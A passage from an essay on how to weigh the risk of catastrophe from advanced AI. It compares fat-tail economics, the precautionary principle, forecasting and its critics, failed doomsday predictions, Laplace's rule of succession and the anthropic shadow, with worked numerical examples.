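Weitzman also assumed that losing a unit of consumption hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, harm grows faster than probability shrinks, so the amount people should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption grows without bound as the worst possible outcome gets worse. No finite amount of data changes this. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem.

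The theorem holds only if losses have no firm limit, people remain averse to risk as consumption approaches zero, and nobody has prior knowledge strong enough to exclude very wide curves.

Weitzman set a floor on consumption to get a finite answer, and that floor depends on how highly society values its own survival. In one of his examples, welfare is 1,001 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's, and welfare is zero if civilisation ends. Welfare today is 1,000, so a 0.5% chance of the end lowers expected welfare by 5. Giving up five-sixths of all consumption also lowers welfare by 5, because 1/C rises from 1 to 6. Society should therefore be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk. If it valued survival about a tenth as highly, the same method would give 33%. Both answers are enormous, and they differ because of the value placed on survival, which nobody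 knows how to measure.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" as a nightmare scenario, along with asteroids and pandemics. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they hit the Earth. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent AI, so by this standard it looks more like climate change than an asteroid.

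Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's assumptions were too strong. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumptions about welfare imply that society should pay no matter how small the chance of impact, even if it were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus thought this was absurd, and philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". If the end of civilisation is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, some probabilities are small enough to ignore.

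He also doubted that the tails were fat enough. He used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which would prevent the theorem from applying. He then looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in about 1% of cases, but the tail exponent was around 4, or a little above 2 for the very worst collapses. He considered both figures too high for the theorem to apply. This is decent evidence about wars and depressions, but weak evidence about a disaster that would end civilisation, because none of the disasters in the data did so.

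Nordhaus's best point for the AI debate is that the theorem concerns the size of the expected loss and leaves out the effect of any policy on it. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, how fat their tail is would not affect what anyone should do. Likewise, a huge expected loss from AI supports a precaution only if that precaution would lower the risk.

Neither economist settled on an extreme position. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to trust cost-benefit analysis. The theorem remains useful only as a warning against leaving out extreme outcomes just because nobody can estimate them well, and it can't provide a price for preventing an AI catastrophe.

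### Precaution without a forecast

Taleb and his co-authors go further than Weitzman. They argued in a 2014 paper that anyone proposing an action that might cause irreversible global ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably survive, but one that takes 10,000 such risks has a 63% chance of ruin. They treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that no benefit can outweigh it, which leaves them open to Nordhaus's asteroid objection.

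Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to harm that can spread. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but it is mostly local and engineers have studied it in detail, so they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops because altered genes could spread through ecosystems beyond anyone's control. Software that can copy itself across the world seems to fall into the same category as these crops.

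International law contains a milder version of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle extends to dangerous technologies, and that the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation. A government could follow the Rio version without banning anything, whereas the version Taleb and his co-authors defend would stop a project until its developers had shown it to be safe.

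In the COVID-19 paper, Taleb and colleagues also argue against judging a warning as a forecast. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. If people respond to a warning like this by changing their behaviour, infections may never reach that level, and the warning will have worked. Similarly, the Dutch build their dykes for extreme seas rather than average ones, and a year without a flood doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

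They add that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should get off while they can. This is only partly right. Suppose a bridge can hold 10 tonnes, a lorry's estimated weight is 8 tonnes, and errors in the estimate follow a bell curve. The chance of collapse is 2% if the standard deviation is 1 tonne and 16% if it is 2 tonnes. But if the estimated weight is 12 tonnes, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance of collapse from 98% to 84%. Similarly, greater uncertainty about AI should raise the estimated risk for people who expect it to be safe and lower it for people who expect catastrophe.

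The paper also dismissed "superforecasting" as a masquerade. Superforecasters are generalists whom Philip Tetlock's research team identified through forecasting tournaments by their record of accurate short-run forecasts. Taleb and colleagues objected that participants in these tournaments predict whether an event will happen, while the damage depends on how large it is.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that nobody can take precautions without judging probabilities, even if they don't write them down. A society can't prepare for every imagined threat. If a frightening story about global ruin were enough to justify precautions, anyone with a vocal following could veto a technology, and they give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risk claims are frivolous, but separating those from serious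 ones requires judging how likely each one is.

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms with curves loosely based on tournament results. To catch 84% of real threats, a superforecaster has to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and an ordinary forecaster in 67%. To catch 99% of real threats, those rates rise to 90% and 96%. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

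The case of genetically modified crops supports Tetlock's side. Weitzman was as worried about fat tails as anyone, but he thought a disaster from these crops was extremely unlikely because natural selection had already tried countless genetic combinations. Taleb and his co-authors wanted severe limits on them. Both sides understood that the harm could spread, but they disagreed about how likely a disaster was, which no theorem about fat tails could settle.

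Taleb and his co-authors are still right that precaution doesn't require a precise forecast. Someone can conclude that the risk from AI is at least 1%, and act on that, without knowing whether it is 2% or 20%. The most defensible version of the tail-risk view requires a rough lower bound on the probability and precautions that would be worth taking even if the probability were that low.

### When the tail is too thick

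People on the forecast side object that many estimates of AI risk are too high to be called tail risks. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of 0–5%, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is above that range. *On AI Doom*, an online essay, lists much higher figures: 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for a "really, really bad outcome", 20% from Elon Musk for human extinction, and 50% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

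These figures are degrees of belief, and Grey and Segerie note that no standard method exists for calculating them. But that doesn't make the true risk small. A person who believes the risk is 20% should not describe it as a remote possibility to sound moderate.

Defenders of the tail-risk view can correctly reply that their reasoning doesn't depend on the probability being low, since an insurer might cover a house with a 60% chance of fire. But the sensible response changes as the probability rises. At 0.1%, it might be enough to test AI systems more carefully and prepare for emergencies, whereas at 20% the obvious question is whether to build the system at all. Calling both "tail risk" makes it easy to respond to the larger risk with precautions designed for the smaller one.

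*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes moderate estimates from the opposite direction. It objects to people who distrust every specific story about AI catastrophe but still give catastrophe a few percent chance out of general worry. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million.

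Even if the true risk is close to 0 or 1, however, a person who doesn't know which should give a figure in between. The 19.6% in the earlier example comes from someone who sees a 20% chance that the risk is 90% and an 80% chance that it is 2%. Neither risk is near 19.6%, so the figure could change quickly. If new evidence raised the chance that the alarming argument is sound from 20% to 50%, the total would rise to 46%, and someone who had set out to insure against an unlikely disaster would then think it almost as likely as not.

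## The case against basing policy on either

A government would struggle to defend a law based on an estimate that rises from 19.6% to 46% when someone changes their mind about one argument. The fullest case against using such numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and don't mind researchers or companies doing so, but they object when governments rely on those probabilities to restrict what people may build or publish.

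Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the tail-risk view as much as to the forecast view. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 0.01% chance is an expected loss of 800,000. An official who believed the risk was 1% might try to stop AI development, while one who believed it was 0.01% might accept much weaker measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth. If they are right, even a rough lower bound on the risk is as doubtful as a forecast.

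### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that three ways of justifying a forecast to a sceptic all fail for human extinction caused by AI: counting past cases, deducing the answer from a trusted theory, and asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers count accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count. People have tried to estimate AI risk the same way, using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases helps much with the two biggest unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

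Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation either, but scientists can still estimate that risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extend the trend to larger ones. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

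Suppose, using made-up numbers, that small asteroid impacts happen once a year, each tenfold increase in energy makes them six times rarer, and a dangerous impact is eight tenfold increases above a small one. A dangerous impact would then happen about once in 1.7 million years. If each increase made impacts only five times rarer, it would happen about once in 390,000 years. A government could still use an estimate with an error of that size.

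Past cases are much less useful without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extrapolated from a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to one that would kill everyone. The result was a 3 in a billion chance within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend held over three powers of ten, but extinction was another seven powers of ten away. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

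A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody intervenes, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would lower it. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. This makes it hard to apply Nordhaus's test of whether a precaution would lower the risk.

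The second route is deduction. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel in one of six busts, and only which bust is unknown. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of models that predict how much computing power human-level AI will need, usually by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think those assumptions are weak, and the models don't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises look more like a deduction about loss of control, but only the multiplication is deductive, and the probabilities he multiplies, such as the 40% he gives his fifth premise, are judgements.

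Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 tournament where participants spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

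Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models were probably repeating what people had already written, including published surveys. Human forecasters can converge in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters could start from the tournament's published medians. They also argue that a good track record wouldn't show which forecasters to trust, since scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. Allowing for model error doesn't help either, because the chance that a model is wrong can't be calculated from the model.

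This is a strong argument against treating 5% or 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't make all estimates equally arbitrary. Experiments can inform a judgement about whether AI systems will hide their goals, even if they don't give an exact probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly argues that exact probabilities are hard to justify, but that researchers can still judge the quality of the evidence for and against a risk.

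### Who has to justify the numbers

A government that acts on a forecast imposes it on people who disagree, so it owes them a justification that someone who only publishes a forecast does not. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people can reject a probability that has no method behind it, so the state should not restrict anyone because of that probability alone. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would deprive people of these models' benefits because of a risk that nobody has been able to demonstrate to them.

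This argument would apply to any unsupported estimate of the risk, even one of 90%. But people who never agreed to bear the risk can also reasonably reject a developer's belief that its system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments need a special justification because they use force. Governments already use force to stop people from endangering strangers, though, sometimes while the danger is still disputed.

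In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan allow for some precaution but ask for a stronger justification when a measure targets harms that have not happened, burdens people who would not be directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

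That essay is mainly about misuse, where a ban on releasing a model would burden a company because of what a terrorist might do with it. With misalignment, the company's own system would cause the harm, so the objection that restrictions burden people who aren't responsible is much weaker, and restrictions on the developer are easier to justify.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They give several reasons why risk estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. They acknowledge that there are also reasons estimates could be too low, but set them aside because advocates are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom.

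Taleb and his co-authors instead want developers of potentially ruinous technologies to prove that those technologies are safe. Both rules decide which side prevails when neither can prove its case, but they aren't evidence of how large the risk is.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect unprecedented dangers. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even a shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of failure on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine.

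Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI to a doctor's 1965 testimony urging Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This comparison is less convincing, because by then researchers had studied large numbers of smokers, and nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers. But Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to help researchers find and study the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) supports that too, so the main disagreement is about what governments should do before the evidence arrives.

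### Unreliable in both directions

Defenders of numerical forecasts point out that officials who avoid numbers will use words instead, which can be even less clear. One person might call a risk "negligible" at one in a thousand, and another only at one in a billion. Numbers can confuse people too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

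Numbers do make it easier to check whether someone's beliefs fit together. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, and says such an attack would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone implies a risk of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his estimate of the total risk. He would probably not have noticed this if he had used the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying".

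Forecasts can also respond to events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion began. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, since wars have precedents, and they support forecasting more ordinary effects of AI, such as changes in employment. The defence shows that numbers help people reason and disagree clearly, but not that a particular estimate of extinction risk is reliable enough to justify a law.

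But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for percentages, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. When they gave people examples of unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. At least one of those answers must be very wrong, but the difference between them doesn't show which.

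Some mistakes push estimates up. One of titotal's examples is a man who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to give the Yellowstone supervolcano less than a 5% chance of erupting within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Other mistakes push estimates down, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by imagining a series of hurdles and giving him a 50% chance of clearing each one. Six such hurdles give 1.6%. If clearing the first had raised Trump's chance at each of the other five to 80%, his overall chance would have been 16%.

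Suppose someone can't choose between estimates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to one in a million. If they give all six equal weight, the average is about 1.9%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest estimate. Removing that estimate lowers the average to about 0.2%. Uncertainty therefore doesn't make the risk negligible, but the average depends heavily on whether 10% belongs on the list. Including it just to be humble would repeat the mistake about the volcano. titotal concludes that these estimates are more likely to confuse people than inform them.

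Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. As one reader objected, someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't be confident about that either. The essay recommends policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that these policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

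### Resilience instead of a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about risk estimates, but they still expect AI to have large effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit its effects more than those abilities will. They want major reforms to institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, is the most neglected of these defences and should become central.

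Many of these defences don't require anyone to agree on a probability. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report serious incidents, and help hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. The think tank RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of policy, because experts disagree strongly about AI's future. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, which needs many agencies to cooperate.

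Resilience is less useful against an existential catastrophe, because by definition humanity doesn't recover from one. In the earlier made-up example, slow disempowerment accounted for three-quarters of the 4% existential risk. Halving the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent would reduce only the other quarter, lowering the total to 3.5%. Institutional reform that halved the chance of slow disempowerment would do more, lowering the total to 2.5%. Neither would help much if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first system able to overpower humanity will kill everyone.

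Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework is correct "unless and until" a break of this kind occurs. How far a government should rely on the framework therefore depends partly on the probability of such a break, which nobody can measure either.

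It is difficult to set policy on open models without judging how large the risk of misalignment is. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends cautiously encouraging their release, because that would spread power and help defenders, but admits that release could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that follows this advice is judging that the benefits outweigh that danger, even if it never writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say the government should be ready to change course, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

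## What failed doomsday predictions show

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past cases can show how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Many other sceptics think that failed predictions of doom can. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists several by serious people. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks people later showed the same alarmism about Japan, China and terrorism, and now show it about AI.

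Ridley (2012), in *A history of failed predictions of doom*, lists dozens of failed warnings about famine, pollution, disease and shortages. He suggests they failed because people who predict doom underestimate innovation. When a metal runs short, for example, its price rises, so companies look for more of it or switch to something else.

The strongest form of the argument from failed predictions is that eminent people with data and plausible reasoning have often convinced intelligent audiences of disasters that never came. A persuasive case for doom must therefore be fairly easy to build, so someone who can't judge the technical arguments about AI has a reason to discount them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people can adapt to a danger only if they get a second chance, and that they won't get one with superintelligence.

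### From flood prophecies to the ozone hole

The clearest failures are prophecies that named a date. The German astrologer Johannes Stöffler predicted a great flood for February 1524 because many planets would meet in Pisces, a "watery" sign. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ten Notable Apocalypses That Obviously Didn’t Happen* recounts that more than 100 pamphlets endorsed him and that a German count built a three-storey ark. Light rain fell on the day, and hundreds of people died in a riot over places on the ark. Stöffler then moved the date to 1528. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and his followers later settled on October. The broadcaster Harold Camping named dates in 1994 and 2011. Nobody claims that any of these prophecies was right, or that anyone prevented the predicted disasters.

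Warnings about population and resources were based on real trends. In 1968 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the scientist Harrison Brown expected lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver to run out by 1990. Instead, food production per person rose, and Ehrlich lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon when the metals they had chosen became cheaper. Ehrlich's defenders can't say that his warning prompted people to avert the famine, because he had said the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs". The same defence fails for Morgenthau, who said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war.

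New technologies have often caused alarm too, though few people expected them to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. Before that, the nearest equivalent was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out, which the public largely ignored. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that every invention since the steam engine has inspired predictions of the apocalypse.

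The "millennium bug" is harder to classify. Programmers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that had done less also reportedly had few problems, but many of them used software that programmers elsewhere had already fixed.

Warnings by technical specialists have the most mixed record. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. Ridley pointed out in 2012 that the ozone hole had stopped growing before the ban took effect and had not shrunk since. Carbon Commentary's *Matt Ridley says we are apocalypse junkies* (2012) replied that without restrictions the hole would still be growing rapidly and letting in more of the radiation that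 causes skin cancer. The ozone layer has since slowly begun to recover, which supports the reply.

Mad cow disease supports Ridley's argument better. One study put possible human deaths at up to 136,000, and by 2012, 176 people had died in the UK. But that figure was the top of a range, and may have been a worst case to prepare for rather than a forecast. Ridley's list mixes such figures with unqualified predictions like Ehrlich's.

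Reassuring predictions have also failed. Ridley wrote in the same essay that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely. COVID-19 appeared about seven years later and killed millions of people.

### Counting the false alarms

Ridley chose his cases to illustrate failure, so they can't show how often warnings fail. Hansen and Tickner made a more systematic count for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, building on a 2007 study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for claims that a government had regulated a danger that didn't exist, and found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and articles criticising overregulation. They then checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific panels or, if no panel had reviewed it, those of national bodies and journal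 articles.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included warnings that had never led to regulation.

One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. Every new strain officials knew of had caused a major epidemic. Some also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before the campaign collapsed. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused some deaths. These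 officials also trusted the historical record, and they acted too soon as a result. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have given some protection without anyone having to predict an epidemic.

Whether acid rain counts as a false alarm depends on how the term "false alarm" is defined. Ridley calls acid rain a minor nuisance and cites a 1990 finding by a US government research programme that forests were not in general decline. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk because the same programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive mountain forests. Both are right, since the pollution did harm trees, but the German scientist who said in the 1980s that his country's forests were beyond saving was wrong.

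The count gives good reason to doubt people who dismiss regulation as a string of false alarms. Although critics of regulation supplied most of the cases, real risks outnumbered false alarms by about seven to one. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but their method can't establish that. They left out every alarm that didn't lead to regulation, such as the discredited claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A "real risk" in their sense can also be far smaller than the predicted catastrophe.

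In *Memetic Judo #1*, a reply to people who dismiss AI safety advocates as doomsday prophets, Will Petillo counts only threats to humanity as a whole. He lists four doomsday claims that he thinks had wide expert support. He judges that the prediction of mass famine was false, that the dangers from ozone loss and nuclear war were real but averted, and that climate change would probably have been a catastrophe if nobody had acted. He concludes that people should assume the danger from AI is real unless shown otherwise. Petillo admits that he made the list from memory and that his judgements are partly subjective. Four cases are too few to support his conclusion, and nobody can check how close the world would have come to nuclear war if governments had been less careful.

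### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like these into a probability. If s out of n past claims came true, the chance that the next one will is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each failure then makes high success rates less plausible. After n failures and no successes, a success rate of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

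The table applies the rule to different records. The numbers of prophecies and specialist warnings in it are only illustrative.

| Past claims | Number counted as true | Chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 religious prophecies | 0 | 1/102, or about 1% |
| 12 specialist warnings of catastrophe | 0 | 1/14, or about 7% |
| The same 12, if 3 averted dangers count as true | 3 | 4/14, or about 29% |
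| The four threats in *Memetic Judo #1* | 3 | 4/6, or about 67% |

The failure rate of doomsday predictions depends almost entirely on the reference class and on whether an averted disaster counts as a successful prediction. It also depends on how people count repeated claims. Harold Camping's several dates for the end of the world came from one theory, but they add several failures to the record if each date counts separately.

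Even the 1% estimate for religious prophecies is doubtful. The same rule implies about a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred prophecies will come true, which hardly anyone believes. The rule produces this result because it gives the very first prophecy a 50% chance. People dismiss Stöffler mainly because they know that planets in Pisces don't cause floods, and they would dismiss him even if he were the first astrologer to predict one. Nobody understands superintelligent AI well enough to dismiss warnings about it in the same way.

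Writers disagree about how to classify the warnings about AI. Mueller groups them with other failed alarms, and Petillo with the dangers that experts recognised. Scholars of religion have noticed that some writing about AI follows the pattern of Christian prophecy, in which history suddenly breaks off and a new world begins. This resemblance does not show that the writing's claims are false.

A more useful test of a warning is whether the method behind it has made predictions that people could check. Of 17 climate model projections published between 1970 and the 2000s, 10 closely matched the warming that followed. Warnings of AI catastrophe have no comparable record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have too few resolved predictions to test their calibration.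 This puts the credibility of the warnings somewhere between that of Stöffler and that of the climate scientists, and we can't use the rule of succession to work out where.

### What a false alarm is evidence of

Suppose 1% of new technologies are seriously dangerous. People warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 10 are dangerous and 9 of those attract warnings. The other 990 are harmless, but 297 of them attract warnings too. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given that somebody has warned about it, is:

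9 / (9 + 297) = 2.9%

About 97% of the warnings in this example are false alarms, and someone could collect them into an essay much like Ridley's. Yet a warning nearly triples the probability that a technology is dangerous, from 1% to 2.9%. If nobody warns about the technology, the probability falls to about 0.14%.

More false alarms would make warnings less informative. If people also warned about 90% of harmless technologies, a warning would leave the probability at 1%. The record of failed predictions can therefore justify giving a warning little weight. But a warning would be evidence of safety only if people warned about harmless technologies more often than about dangerous ones, and no list of failed predictions suggests that they do.

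Warnings from better judges are stronger evidence. If specialists also warned about 90% of dangerous technologies but only 5% of harmless ones, their warning would raise the probability that a technology is dangerous from 1% to about 15%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers. A long list of worried experts is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all read the same books and persuaded one another. Two independent warnings of the weaker kind would raise the probability from 1% to about 8%, but if the second person is only repeating the first, it stays at 2.9%.

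### Nobody records an extinction

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. The record of such predictions would contain no successes whether the danger had been tiny or enormous, so it can't be judged like a weather forecaster's record. This selection effect is called the "anthropic shadow", and Tegmark and Bostrom found this flaw in the collider analysis.

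People disagree about how much the anthropic shadow matters. Someone in 1950 might give even odds to two theories, one in which the Cold War has a 50% chance of killing everyone and one in which it has a 1% chance. If she is still alive in 1990, she would ordinarily lower the probability of the more dangerous theory from 50% to about 34%. If she accepted the anthropic shadow in full, she would leave it at 50%, because anyone looking back from 1990 was certain to see that humanity had survived.

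Critics reply with the firing squad story that the philosopher John Leslie made famous. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that the danger was small.

The dispute is about whether people's own existence is evidence for the safer theory. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, each facing its own Cold War. About 500 still have inhabitants afterwards if the dangerous theory is true, and about 990 do if the safer theory is true. If people should think themselves more likely to exist in a universe with more survivors, their existence favours the safer theory by 990 to 500, as ordinary reasoning would suggest. If they should only ask what a typical survivor would see, their existence favours neither theory, since every survivor sees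 a planet that survived.

The critics have the better argument in the Cold War case. In 1950 the woman could already work out that, if humanity reached 1990, the dangerous theory would have a probability of 34%. She had already allowed for humanity's survival, so she has no reason to go back to 50% when it happens. But she should still be cautious, because 34% is a large probability for a theory on which humanity had only an even chance of surviving.

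Some predictions avoid this difficulty because they describe what survivors would see. During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that humanity faced three possible futures: extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. Survivors would therefore have seen one of the last two. They saw neither, so the argument was wrong, whatever one thinks about anthropic shadows. Nuclear war could still have been very likely, but Russell had missed a way of avoiding it.

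The selection effect is also weaker for disasters that leave survivors. People can count wars, pandemics and famines, and predictions of these have sometimes come true. Some people expected another great war to end European civilisation. The war came and killed tens of millions, but civilisation survived. Permanent disempowerment by AI would also leave survivors to record it. The lack of any such event so far is therefore ordinary evidence against the risk, though weak, since until recently no machine could plausibly have caused one.

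### Coffee, halibut and chain reactions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked a popular version of the argument from past failed predictions. Someone had argued online that fears about AI were probably mistaken because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

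Alexander considered several interpretations that might make the argument work. It might mean that most technologies turn out well, but people who use it also cite overpopulation, which isn't a technology. It might mean that the world never ends, but they also cite coffee, which nobody thought would end the world. Or it might be a reminder that many other panics came to nothing. Alexander replied that people should then also remember the dangers that were ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The comparison would be useful only if someone showed that panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

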